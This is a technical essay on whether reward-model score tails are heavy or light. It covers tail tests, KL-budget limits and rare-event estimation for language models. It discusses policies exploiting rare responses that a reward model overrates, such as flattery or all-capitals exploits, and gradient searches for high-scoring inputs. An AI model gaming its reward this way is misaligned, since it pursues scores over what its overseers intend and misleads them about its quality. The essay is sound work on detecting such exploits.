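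Del Castillo and colleagues applied the test to daily changes in the dollar–yen exchange rate from 1979 to 2003, using the 2,000 largest rises and the 2,000 largest falls at eight thresholds each. For the rises, the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.02, which gave T = 3.15 and a p-value of 0.78. For the falls, they were between 1.09 and 1.59, which gave T = 54.92 and a p-value of 0.002. They concluded that the tail of the rises is exponential and that of the falls is a power law. They admitted that this difference could seem surprising, because the rises become falls if we price the yen in dollars.

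Both conclusions are stronger than the test supports. Among the 250 largest rises, the ratio was 1.002, with a standard error of 0.063. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 1.11, which allows a power law with ξ = 0.09. For the falls, the test rejects an exponential tail but doesn't compare a power law with a lognormal or a stretched exponential. Del Castillo and colleagues infer a power law because the ratio stayed roughly constant as the threshold rose. They also treat daily returns as independent.

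They simulated samples of the absolute value of a Student-t variable, which amounts to using the upper half of a Student-t sample. The table gives the share of samples in which the test rejected an exponential tail at the 5% level, using one threshold (T₀) or three (T₂).

| Degrees of freedom | True ξ | True ratio at the lowest threshold | n = 500, one threshold | n = 500, three | n = 2,000, one threshold | n = 2,000, three |
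|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.21 | 57% | 78% | 94% | over 99% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 30% | 48% | 37% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With 4 degrees of freedom, the ratio at the lowest threshold happens to equal that of an exponential, so a test at that threshold alone can barely distinguish the two tails. Adding two higher thresholds solves this when the sample is large enough.

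The high rejection rate in the last row is misleading. With 10 degrees of freedom, the ratio at the lowest threshold is 0.82, so the test nearly always rejects because the upper half of the sample looks lighter than exponential. An analyst who checks the direction would conclude that the tail falls faster than an exponential, when it is actually a power law. A higher threshold makes this mistake less likely but leaves fewer scores.

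In the earlier example with the top 500 of 30,000 scores, the true ratio is 0.91 for the normal distribution, 1.33 for the wider lognormal and 0.97 for the narrower one. The standard error is 0.045, so the normal is about two standard errors below 1 and the wider lognormal is about seven above. The narrower lognormal is less than one standard error below 1, so the test will rarely distinguish its tail from an exponential one.

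*Exponentiality versus Generalized Pareto* (Brilhante, 2004) proposes a test that a few corrupted values cannot distort. It divides the distance from the median to the upper quartile by the distance from the lower quartile to the median. This ratio is 1.71 for an exponential distribution and 1.75 for the ten exceedances from the normal example. The ratio does not depend on how far the largest values lie from the rest, and the test has lower power in simulations. This makes it a poor choice for reward models, where the top scores are the ones in question, unless some of those scores are recording errors.

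### Tests of the domain of attraction

Extreme-value theory groups distributions into domains of attraction by the limiting shape ξ of their exceedances. A test of the domain takes ξ = 0 as its null hypothesis, and the alternative is ξ > 0, ξ < 0 or ξ ≠ 0. It can use the same calculation as a test for an exponential tail. The coefficient of variation works for both tests because it approaches 1 as the threshold rises for standard distributions with ξ = 0.

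The null hypothesis of an exponential tail above a fixed threshold excludes both the lognormal and the normal distribution, while the domain with ξ = 0 includes them along with the exponential. Even a perfect test of the domain would therefore accept both the heavy-tailed lognormal and the light-tailed normal.

The test can also be wrong at finite thresholds. The wider lognormal belongs to the ξ = 0 domain, but its ratio of 1.33 on the top 500 scores would make the test reject that domain in favour of a power law. Despite this error, the test would correctly indicate a heavy tail for the purposes of the theorem on heavy-tailed rewards, because a lognormal is also heavy-tailed.

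*New statistic for financial return distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2004) proposes two statistics, one for power-law tails and one for exponential tails, that an analyst can track as the threshold rises. Using both helps because real scores may fit neither shape.

### How many scores the distinction needs

Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, examine why researchers in finance and telecommunications kept disagreeing about whether tails were exponential or power-law. They argue that the two are surprisingly hard to distinguish with popular methods, and that a clear result requires particularly large samples.

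The Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom shows how many scores the test can require. Even at the top 0.1%, its local shape is only 0.05. An analyst needs about 3,100 exceedances, and therefore roughly 3 million scores, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that shape from zero. A lower threshold gives more exceedances from the same number of scores, but the shape there is closer to zero or even negative.

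A good fit to the bulk of a distribution doesn't show how heavy its tail is. *Robust distortion riskmetrics over Bregman–Wasserstein balls and their intersections* (2026) compares eight models of an insurance portfolio. Their 95% quantiles lie between 18.1 and 18.8, although four have power-law tails, one is lognormal and three have exponential or lighter tails. With the published parameters, the loss exceeded on average once in a million draws is about 42 under the gamma model and about 211 under the inverse Weibull model, one of the power laws. A sample of ordinary size would contain almost no losses from the region where these two models differ.

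### What a result supports

A coefficient of variation clearly above 1 means that, between the threshold and the largest scores, the scores are more spread out than they would be with an exponential tail. This doesn't establish a power law or even a heavy tail, because a mixture of two exponentials with different rates can give the same result. A developer who sees it has reason to repeat the test within single prompts and single types of response.

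A ratio clearly below 1 supports the claim that the tail is lighter than exponential over the same range of scores. A developer would hope for this result, and a normal tail will produce it given enough data. In samples of 500 exponential exceedances, the ratio falls below 0.928 only 5% of the time. Its expected value for the normal distribution in the 30,000-score example is about 0.91, so the developer would detect the lighter tail more often than not, but would still often miss it.

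Failing to reject an exponential tail supports a much weaker conclusion than rejecting one. With 500 exceedances and a ratio of exactly 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 1.09, which corresponds to shape parameters between about −0.10 and 0.08. Normal scores, the narrow lognormal and a mild power law all fit within that interval. Claiming that a tail is lighter than exponential therefore requires rejecting the exponential null hypothesis in favor of a lighter tail.

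Some guarantees require a tail lighter than exponential. Kwa and colleagues also analyze an optimizer that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. They prove that expected utility rises without limit as the threshold does if utility has a finite mean and no upper bound, the error X is independent of utility, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) falls to zero as t grows. A normal error meets the last condition, but an exponential error doesn't because the ratio stays constant.

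In their abstract, Kwa and colleagues describe the reward models they examined as "consistent with light-tailed error". *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* summarizes them as concluding that current reward models are light-tailed in practice. The original wording means only that the data don't contradict a light tail, and the same data may not contradict a heavy one either. A developer can support a stronger claim by publishing the ratio with its interval, the number of exceedances and the range of scores they cover. For example, other people can check the claim that the top 500 scores, from 9 to 14, fall off faster than an exponential, but that claim doesn't extend to a response that would score 30.

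## Why a finite sample cannot rule out a heavy tail

A base policy may produce responses with a score of 30 so rarely that a sample of 30,000 responses contains none. No test of the scores alone can rule this out, and the proof is short.

Let F be any light-tailed distribution and G any heavy-tailed one. A mixture of the two draws a score from F with probability 1 − ε and from G with probability ε. The mixture's probability of exceeding x is at least ε times G's. Multiplying a heavy tail by a fixed positive number can't make it light, so the mixture is heavy-tailed even if ε is one in a trillion.

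Suppose we draw n scores from the mixture. With probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at least 1 − nε, none of them comes from G and the sample is an ordinary sample from F. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most nε between samples from F and samples from the mixture. Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance. If a test falsely detects a heavy tail in samples from F with probability a, it detects the mixture's heavy tail with probability at most a + nε. For 30,000 scores, a false-alarm rate of 5% and ε of 1 in 3 million, this limit is 6%.

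Suppose a test for light tails wrongly certifies at most 5% of samples from any heavy-tailed distribution. The mixtures are heavy-tailed for arbitrarily small ε, so the test also certifies at most 5% of samples from F. A developer would do as well to ignore the scores and certify 5% of models at random. Proving that a tail is heavy is just as hard. Cutting off a heavy-tailed distribution at a score exceeded with probability ε makes it bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but samples from the original and cut-off distributions again differ in total variation by at most nε.

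Bahadur and Savage proved the corresponding result for means in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956). If the possible distributions cover every mean and include all mixtures of one another, a test of whether the mean is zero can't detect any alternative more often than it raises false alarms. The proof also adds a rare component, with values extreme enough to move the mean to any value. The usual tests of a mean work because analysts assume a narrower class of distributions.

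Even if we assume the tail follows a power law, a finite sample cannot rule out that it is heavier than it appears. Beirlant, Bouquiaux and Werker (2006), in *Semiparametric lower bounds for tail-index estimation*, take a power-law tail and change its exponent only above a very high score. They conclude that no estimator of ξ is uniformly consistent over all power-law tails, meaning that no sample size is large enough for all of them at once. For example, suppose a tail has exponent α = 3 up to the score that 1 response in 3 million exceeds, and α = 1.5 above it. The variance is infinite, but 99% of samples of 30,000 responses contain no score above that point.

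A mixture is a natural way to describe the danger with a reward model, even if these distributions seem contrived. The base policy nearly always writes ordinary text, and very occasionally writes something the reward model badly overrates. Such responses may not exist, but we can't learn anything about them from the scores of ordinary responses.

### What 30,000 responses can miss

The table shows how easily a sample misses a rare class of responses, such as those containing a particular exploit.

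| Share of the base policy's responses | Chance that 30,000 responses include none | Responses needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 trillion | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 97% | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.997% | 3 billion |

If none of n sampled responses belongs to a given class, the 95% upper confidence limit on that class's probability is about 3/n, or 1 in 10,000 for a sample of 30,000. The same limit applies to responses that score higher than any in the sample, so with 95% confidence, they make up at most about 1 in 10,000 responses.

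For RLHF, the limit depends on the number of responses per prompt. If 30,000 responses are spread evenly over 100 prompts, each prompt has only 300, and the limit for any one prompt is 1 in 100. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses 8,192 responses per prompt, which gives a limit of about 1 in 2,700. Its normal probability plots for four prompts show that even the scores of the gold reward model can depart from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

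Missing a rare class can be costly. Suppose that 1 response in 100,000 belongs to a class that scores 1,000, while the other responses average zero with a standard deviation of 3. A policy that produces this class 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base policy gains about 10 points. If q is the class's probability under the base policy and w its probability under the new policy, the KL divergence is

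w·log(w/q) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − q)).

With w = 0.01 and q = 0.00001, this is 0.069 − 0.010, or about 0.06 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation of 3, a policy that close to the base policy could gain at most about 1 point. About three quarters of samples would contain only the ordinary scores, and an analyst with one of those samples would naturally conclude that the smaller limit applied.

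The distribution in this example isn't heavy-tailed, because no response scores much above 1,000. Mroueh's limit of σ√(2D) still holds, but σ describes how fast the whole tail falls, and the rare class raises it from 3 to roughly 200. A developer who estimates σ from the sampled scores would get a limit about 70 times too small. At a realistic divergence, an unseen class with large but bounded scores can do as much harm as a strictly heavy tail.

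### How far optimization reaches

Best-of-n selection turns a sample into an optimized policy, so we can compare how far sampling and training move a model from its starting policy. Many papers treated the upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, as the exact value, but it can be far too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely responses, where choosing the better one moves the policy by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For long responses the formula is almost exact. When no response has a probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.02 nats for n = 30,000 and δ of 1 in 100 billion.

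Choosing the best of 30,000 responses therefore produces a divergence of at most about 9.3 nats. The next table lists the number of responses at which the formula reaches other divergences.

| KL divergence in nats | Responses to choose from |
|---|---|
| 5 | 400 |
| 9.3 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 100 | 7 × 10^43 |

The number of responses needed grows exponentially with the divergence, so scoring ten times as many increases the divergence a sample can cover by only 2.3 nats.

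A divergence of 9.3 nats from the base policy limits how often a trained policy can use a rare response, but the response can be arbitrarily rare. For example, the trained policy could copy the base policy 96% of the time and otherwise give a response with a base probability of 10^−100, which a sample of 30,000 would almost certainly not contain.

Training may not find such a rare response. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model because it learns from the policy's own samples, which restricts it to outputs the base model already gives a non-negligible probability. This is a good reason to doubt that training jumps straight to a response with probability 10^−100. But the policy changes at every step, and the next samples come from the updated policy. If a habit earns slightly more reward each time it becomes stronger,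 training can reach an extreme form of it that the base policy would never have produced.

To choose the right row of the table, a developer needs to know what divergence real training runs reach. A brief search found no recent run with a published divergence from the original base policy, measured in nats over whole responses, though such values may well exist. Several related quantities are easy to mistake for this divergence.

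Some developers average the divergence over tokens. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalytic materials, divides the summed log-ratios of a response by its length. To compare this average with 9.3 nats, one has to multiply it by the number of tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 10 nats for a response of 500 tokens and 100 nats for a chain of reasoning of 5,000 tokens. At 10 nats, a policy could write only responses from a class that makes up 1 in 22,000 of the base policy's responses. At 100 nats, the class could be as rare as 1 in 3 × 10^43.

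Other papers measure the divergence in the opposite direction. Shenfeld and colleagues average over the base policy's responses to predict how much a model forgets. If a policy uses an exploit 1% of the time, this divergence is about 0.01 nats whether the exploit's base probability was 10^−5 or 10^−100. The usual divergence is 0.06 nats in the first case and 2.2 in the second. A small value in the opposite direction therefore doesn't show that the policy has avoided responses that are very rare under the base policy.

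A KL penalty in the training objective doesn't necessarily limit the distance from the base policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs that periodically reset the reference policy, so the penalty applies only to movement since the last reset. The total divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences from each stage. If base scores are normal and each of five stages takes the optimal 10-nat step, every stage raises the mean score by 4.5 standard deviations. The final policy's mean score is then 22 standard deviations above the base policy's, and its divergence from the base policy is 250 nats rather than 50.

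Turning the penalty off may also change less than expected. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared runs with and without it and in most cases found a similar tradeoff between gains on the target task and losses on others. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they trained language models with rewards of 0 or 1, so neither group's runs can show how far a policy would move if a response could earn an enormous score from a reward model.

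Two policies with the same divergence may not be equally optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that, per nat, reinforcement learning improved the score more slowly than best-of-n selection and also overoptimized more slowly. Converting 20 nats to the best of 1.3 billion responses therefore gives the scores a policy at that divergence could reach, but a particular training run may fall well short of them.

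### What assumptions about the tail buy

Statisticians get around the impossibility results by limiting how late a tail may change its shape. Hall and Welsh (1984), in *Best Attainable Rates of Convergence for Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, found the fastest rates at which any estimator can converge under such a limit, together with simple estimators that achieve them. Their model assumes that the density is

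c·x^(−1/ξ − 1)·(1 + r(x)), with |r(x)| ≤ A·x^(−ρ/ξ).

The term r(x) is the departure from an exact power law. If a fraction p of responses score above x, then r(x) can be no larger than roughly A·p^ρ. A large ρ therefore means the tail quickly approaches a power law as x increases.

An estimate from the top k of n scores has noise of about 1/√k and bias of about (k/n)^ρ. The best rate comes from choosing k so that the two are equal. This happens when k is about n^(2ρ/(2ρ+1)), and the error is then about n^(−ρ/(2ρ+1)). No estimator can improve on this rate, because the statistical model includes pairs of tails that differ in ξ by about that much and can't be reliably distinguished using n scores.

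| ρ | Error shrinks like | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 0.2 | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| 0.1 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |

A Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has ρ = 0.2, which explains why estimating its shape takes so much data.

Drees (2001), in *Minimax Risk Bounds in Extreme Value Theory*, went beyond these rates to bound the error itself, and used the bounds to construct confidence intervals of nearly the shortest possible fixed length. Intervals from the Hill estimator are typically only a few percent longer, so an analyst who accepts the assumptions has little to gain from looking for a better estimator. Novak (2014), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*, adds lower bounds on the error that hold for finite samples, whereas the earlier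 results describe what happens as n grows.

In practice nobody knows ρ. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, prove that no interval can be both honest and as short as the actual ρ allows over the whole class of distributions. An honest interval covers the true value at the stated rate for every distribution in the class. An interval can have both properties if the class excludes distributions with a small ρ that lie very close to distributions with a larger one, but the analyst must still know an upper limit on the constant that plays the role of A.

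The removed distributions are the ones a sample can't identify, so the analyst can't use the same sample to check that the true distribution isn't among them. If it is, a confidence interval can miss the true shape in most samples, as the mixture argument shows. Suppose we take a power law with ξ = 0.1 and mix in one with ξ = 0.5 at a weight of 1 in 3 million, which makes the true shape 0.5. An interval shorter than 0.4 that covers 0.1 in 95% of samples from the original distribution can cover 0.5 in at most 6% of samples from the mixture, and the analyst can't tell from its width that it is likely to miss.

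A more basic problem for reward models is that the rates of Hall and Welsh and the intervals of Drees and of Carpentier and Kim all assume that ξ is positive, which means the tail is heavy. Drees defends this assumption for financial data, which usually have heavy tails, and notes that for environmental data one often can't exclude a light tail in advance. Nobody has a comparable record for reward models. A developer can use these results to describe a tail already known to follow a power law, but not to show that a tail is light.

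### A limit from the network's structure

The strongest reply to the impossibility argument is that the developer has the reward model's weights, and these may limit its scores for every possible input, including inputs that no sample contains.

In most current language models, the last step before the output layer is a normalization. One common version, RMSNorm, takes a vector of d numbers and divides it by the root mean square of those numbers. The squares of the resulting components z₁, …, z_d then add up to at most d. The network multiplies each component by a learned gain gᵢ, and a linear reward head multiplies the result by a weight wᵢ, adds everything up and may add a constant b:

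U = b + Σ wᵢgᵢzᵢ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of z is at most √d, so

|U − b| ≤ B, where B = √d · √(Σ wᵢ²gᵢ²).

LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the mean and adds learned offsets. The offsets only change the constant b, and the rest of the argument is the same. The limit B holds for every prompt and response, and computing it requires two vectors from the saved model and no samples.

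Whether B is small enough to be useful depends on the model. The weights of a new head are often drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02 by default. For d = 4,096, the weight vector then has a length of about 1.28, so B is about 82 if all the gains are 1 and 164 if they are 2. Training can change both the weights and the gains. Skywork published two scores from its 8-billion-parameter model, 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both must lie within B of the same constant, so B is at least 11.4 for that model.

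B will often be far above ordinary scores. If the normalized vectors pointed in random directions, scores would have a standard deviation of B/√d, so with d = 4,096 the limit would be 64 standard deviations from the mean. For the example with a standard deviation of 3, B would be 192. Real vectors don't point in random directions, so B could be far fewer standard deviations from the mean, and the earlier layers may be unable to produce the vector that would reach the limit.

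A finite bound B on the scores rules out catastrophic Goodhart in its literal form. No policy within D nats of the base policy can raise the average score by more than B√(2D), which shrinks to zero as D does. But with B = 192 and D = 0.1, this limit is still 86 points, too large to be reassuring. Combining B with a sample gives a much tighter limit, because the sample limits how common unseen high scores are and B limits how high they go.

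If B is too large, a developer can clip the scores to a smaller limit before training, as long as the clipped scores still reflect the differences in utility that matter. The structural limit applies to scores, so it limits the error X only if true utility has a lower bound.

### How large scores get within a KL budget

Every real reward model has bounded scores, so asking whether its tail is heavy in the limit can't settle whether optimization is safe. A developer can instead choose a KL budget and ask how much the score could rise within it. For a budget of D nats and a base average of μ, the largest possible gain is the minimum, over all λ > 0, of

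[D + log E₀(e^(λ(U − μ)))]/λ,

where E₀ is the average over the base policy's responses. For normal scores this works out to σ√(2D).

An analyst can estimate the gain by replacing E₀ with an average over the sample. This works for small budgets, but the estimate becomes unreliable at larger ones because the few highest scores dominate the average. The estimate only reweights the sampled responses, so it can never exceed the highest sampled score minus μ. Putting all the weight on one of 30,000 responses gives a divergence of log 30,000, or 10.3 nats, and increasing the budget beyond that can't raise the estimate.

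The possible contribution of unseen responses must be calculated separately. If a sample of 30,000 responses contains no member of a class, that class could still have a base probability of up to 1 in 10,000. The table shows how often a policy could produce responses from such a class within a given budget, and how much that would add to its average score. For comparison, the last column gives the most a policy could gain if all scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.

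| KL budget in nats | Highest rate of use | Gain if the class scores 20 above average | 192 above average | 1,000 above average | Limit for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.07 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 22 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 16% | 3.1 | 30 | 155 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 62% | 12 | 118 | 615 | 9.5 |

If clipping or the network's structure keeps scores within 20 points of the average, an unseen class can't add more than the normal limit at budgets up to 1 nat, and the sample is reasonably informative. With a limit of 192, unseen responses could add about seven times the normal limit at 1 nat, so the structural limit in this example is useful only for very small budgets. Above 9.2 nats, a policy could produce the unseen class every time, so the sample no longer limits the gain.

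A developer can also use the calculation in reverse, to find what score would be dangerous. Suppose the budget is 1 nat and an unearned gain of 5 points would be unacceptable. A class of responses that the sample missed could cause that gain only if it scored at least 32 points above average. With a budget of 0.1 nats, it would have to score more than 220 points above average. The developer can then search for responses that score this high instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample.

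## Looking beyond the sample with search and rare-event estimation

If a developer has calculated that only a response 32 points above average would be dangerous, they can look for one in two ways. A search algorithm repeatedly edits an input to raise its score. A rare-event method samples in a way that produces high scores more often, then corrects for the change in sampling. A successful search proves that a high score exists but doesn't measure how probable it is under the base policy. A rare-event method estimates that probability but can miss kinds of responses that its sampling never reaches.

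### The price of one high-scoring input

Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs that score highly on the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, using its gradients to decide which tokens to replace. The inputs were 133 tokens long, and the search ran for 1,000 iterations. The best input scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base policy, Llama 2-chat, or a probability of about 1 in 10^582.

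Suppose a policy writes this input 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base policy. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The base policy's average score is −0.3329, so the policy gains 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), or about 0.026 points. (The paper prints both formulas with a sign slip, but its results of 13.35 and 0.02571 match the signs used here.)

With the same divergence, a policy could return the best of roughly 1.7 million samples. If scores were normal with standard deviation σ, this would gain about 5σ, which is more than 0.026 unless σ is below about 0.005. To match that gain, the input would need to score about 500σ above average. There is therefore no reason for a policy to use this input, as Kwa and colleagues conclude.

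But the figure of 13.35 nats is for producing one exact string. The probability of scoring at least 2.2377 is the total over all responses that score that high, so one string's probability is only a lower bound. Any single ordinary response is also very improbable. If the base policy's tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a typical 133-token response has a probability of about 1 in 10^58, and producing that exact response 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 1.3 nats for no gain. For a policy that can vary its wording, the required divergence depends on the total probability of the high-scoring responses rather than the probability of any one of them.

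The difference can be large. A search might find an input that scores 40 points above average, with the same log-probability of −1,340, and that belongs to a class with a base probability of 1 in a billion whose members all score as high. Using either the exact string or the class 5% of the time would raise the average score by 2 points, but the KL divergence would be about 67 nats for the string and 0.84 nats for the class.

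The input that Kwa and colleagues found has an average log-probability of about −10.1 nats per token under the base policy. Picking tokens uniformly from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4, so the input is almost as unlikely under the base policy as under uniform sampling. We should expect this from a search that maximizes only the score. Adding a multiple of the log-probability to the search objective would favor text that the base policy is more likely to generate.

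### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no dangerous score shows only that one algorithm failed to find one within its budget. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart, and that better optimization might reveal heavy-tailed rewards in open models. Their search also could not have found an exploit that needs 500 tokens.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimization can find behaviors too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops at a local optimum.

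A developer can measure how often a search misses exploits, for example by fine-tuning copies of the reward model to overrate responses with some unusual feature, then running the same search on each copy. If the search finds no exploits in the original model, that is good evidence against similar exploits if it found 19 of 20 planted ones, but little evidence if it found only 2.

The reward model's weights can also help bound its maximum score. The highest score found is a lower bound, and the limit B, calculated from the final layer, is an upper bound. When the two are close, further search can raise the highest score only slightly.

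### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how probable a high score is. Let p(y) be the base policy's probability of a response y, and let q(y) be its probability under a proposal, a second policy that produces high scores more often. Then

P(U > t) = the average, over responses drawn from q, of p(y)/q(y) if y scores above t and 0 otherwise.

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the response's weight. It corrects for how much more often the proposal writes that response.

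Suppose the base policy writes six sentences, each of which independently flatters the user with probability 10%. The reward model gives an enormous score when all six do, which happens once in a million responses. A proposal policy that raises the probability to 50% per sentence produces such a response once in 64. Each of these responses gets an importance weight of (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064. We expect about 16 of them among 1,000 responses from the proposal, so the estimated probability under the base policy is about 16 × 0.000064/1,000, or 1 in a million. The relative standard error is about 25%. Plain sampling would need about 16 million responses for the same precision.

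The estimator can miss a second exploit. If the reward model also overrates responses written entirely in capitals, which the base policy produces once in 100,000 responses and the proposal once in 10 million, the true probability of an enormous score rises to 11 in a million. In 9,999 runs out of 10,000, the 1,000 samples include no response in capitals, and the estimate stays near 1 in a million with an apparent error of 25%. In the remaining run, one response in capitals, with a weight of 100, raises the estimate to about 0.1, which is 9,000 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all runs is correct, but almost every run gives an estimate about 11 times too low.

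*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) explains that importance sampling can be much worse than plain sampling when the proposal rarely visits points that carry very large weights. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) warns that the variance can stay large even with a good proposal if the sequence model's own distribution is heavy-tailed.

One safeguard is to draw half of the responses from the base policy and calculate every weight from the combined distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so a single response can't raise the estimate by more than 0.002. This prevents the large overestimates, but the 500 base responses would still miss the capitals 99.5% of the time. Importance sampling helps a developer find only the exploits that the proposal makes more likely.

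### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the base policy and changes which partial responses continue. In the flattery example, we write 1,000 first sentences and keep the roughly 100 that flatter. We copy each about ten times to get back to 1,000, write a second sentence for every copy, and again keep the ones that flatter. After six rounds, we multiply the fractions kept in each round, which are all about 0.1, to get an estimate of about 1 in a million. The relative standard error is about 23% with 6,000 sentences, the same number that importance sampling used.

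*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) illustrates the idea with neutrons passing through a shield. Few get all the way through, but if we divide the shield into thin enough layers, most neutrons that reach one layer also reach the next.

Splitting needs a way to rank unfinished responses, ideally by their probability of reaching the rare event. A reward model trained on complete responses may not rank them this way, since a half-written exploit can score badly. If responses were ranked by flattery, the first round would also discard almost every response written in capitals.

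Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related method to text. They sample only from the original language model, without training a proposal distribution, and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial outputs that look more likely to end in the target event. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

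### How well the methods work on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random token sequences and estimated how often a given token would be the top prediction. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimate used 65,536 model calls, and they checked the estimates against reference values from about 4.3 billion calls.

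Importance sampling beat methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate. But it has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, so it tends to fail where search fails. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens on the same benchmark.

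Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the activations, which vary continuously and are easier to change in small steps than text. This produced far fewer estimates of zero. The estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the best earlier activation method, but were more scattered between tokens. The method samples from a Student t distribution fitted to each rescaled activation coordinate, and some sampled activations may not correspond to any text.

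The fitted distribution would be a serious problem for measuring a reward tail. A linear reward head takes a weighted sum of activations, so without a final normalization, fitting a Student t distribution to the activations would give the score a heavy tail by assumption, and fitting a normal distribution would give it a light one. With normalization, the score has an upper limit, but its tail below that limit would still depend on the fit.

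*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the setting of full responses from a modern chat model. For each of 313 harmful requests, it estimates the probability that a safety-trained model will give an answer that another model rates as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

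Their proposal was the same model with the direction associated with refusing partly removed from its activations, which made harmful answers more common. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the original model, which makes the importance weights more variable. To limit this, they could blend the two models' token probabilities or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on 10% of the requests and used the same proposal for every request.

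Across five models, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples with weighting, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The advantage was larger for rarer behaviors.

The validation is convincing only for the more common events. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 plain samples contain about ten harmful answers, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, we expect one harmful answer, and there is a 37% chance that the 10,000 samples contain none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful plain samples from the comparison, so a request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 could be included only if its plain estimate was, by chance,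 at least ten times too high.

Some of their estimates are far smaller, including 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4. Plain sampling can't check a value that small, and if the altered model missed the most likely kind of harmful answer, the true probability could be much higher. The estimates also depended strongly on wording, and the most harmful of 25 rephrasings raised the one for the Phi-4 request to 1.5 × 10^−3. Reward tails may vary as much between similar prompts, which is another reason to estimate them separately for each prompt.

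A 20-fold gain in sampling efficiency is useful, but it adds only 3 nats to the divergence that a fixed number of samples can cover. With 30,000 responses, the limit would rise from 9.3 nats to about 12.

### Extrapolating rare behaviors from smaller samples

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts. For each of a few hundred prompts, they calculate p, the probability that the model's output shows some unwanted behavior, and convert it to ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit. They plot the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above each ψ, fit a straight line to the ten highest values, and extend the line to predict p for the worst prompt among many thousands.

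The line is straight only if ψ has an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line by assuming that the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution, the limit for maxima when the shape ξ is zero. They support this assumption by analogy with language model training. A model's loss falls predictably with more training, and taking the worst of more prompts resembles more optimization.

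But normal and lognormal distributions also have ξ = 0, and their lines bend. The table extends a straight line through the exact scores that 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 draws exceed.

| Distribution | 1 in 100,000, forecast | 1 in 100,000, true | 1 in 10 million, forecast | 1 in 10 million, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Exponential | 11.5 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Lognormal | 45 | 71 | 69 | 181 |

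The forecast is somewhat too high for the normal distribution and much too low for the lognormal, and both errors grow as it extrapolates further. A fit to only ten points is also noisy.

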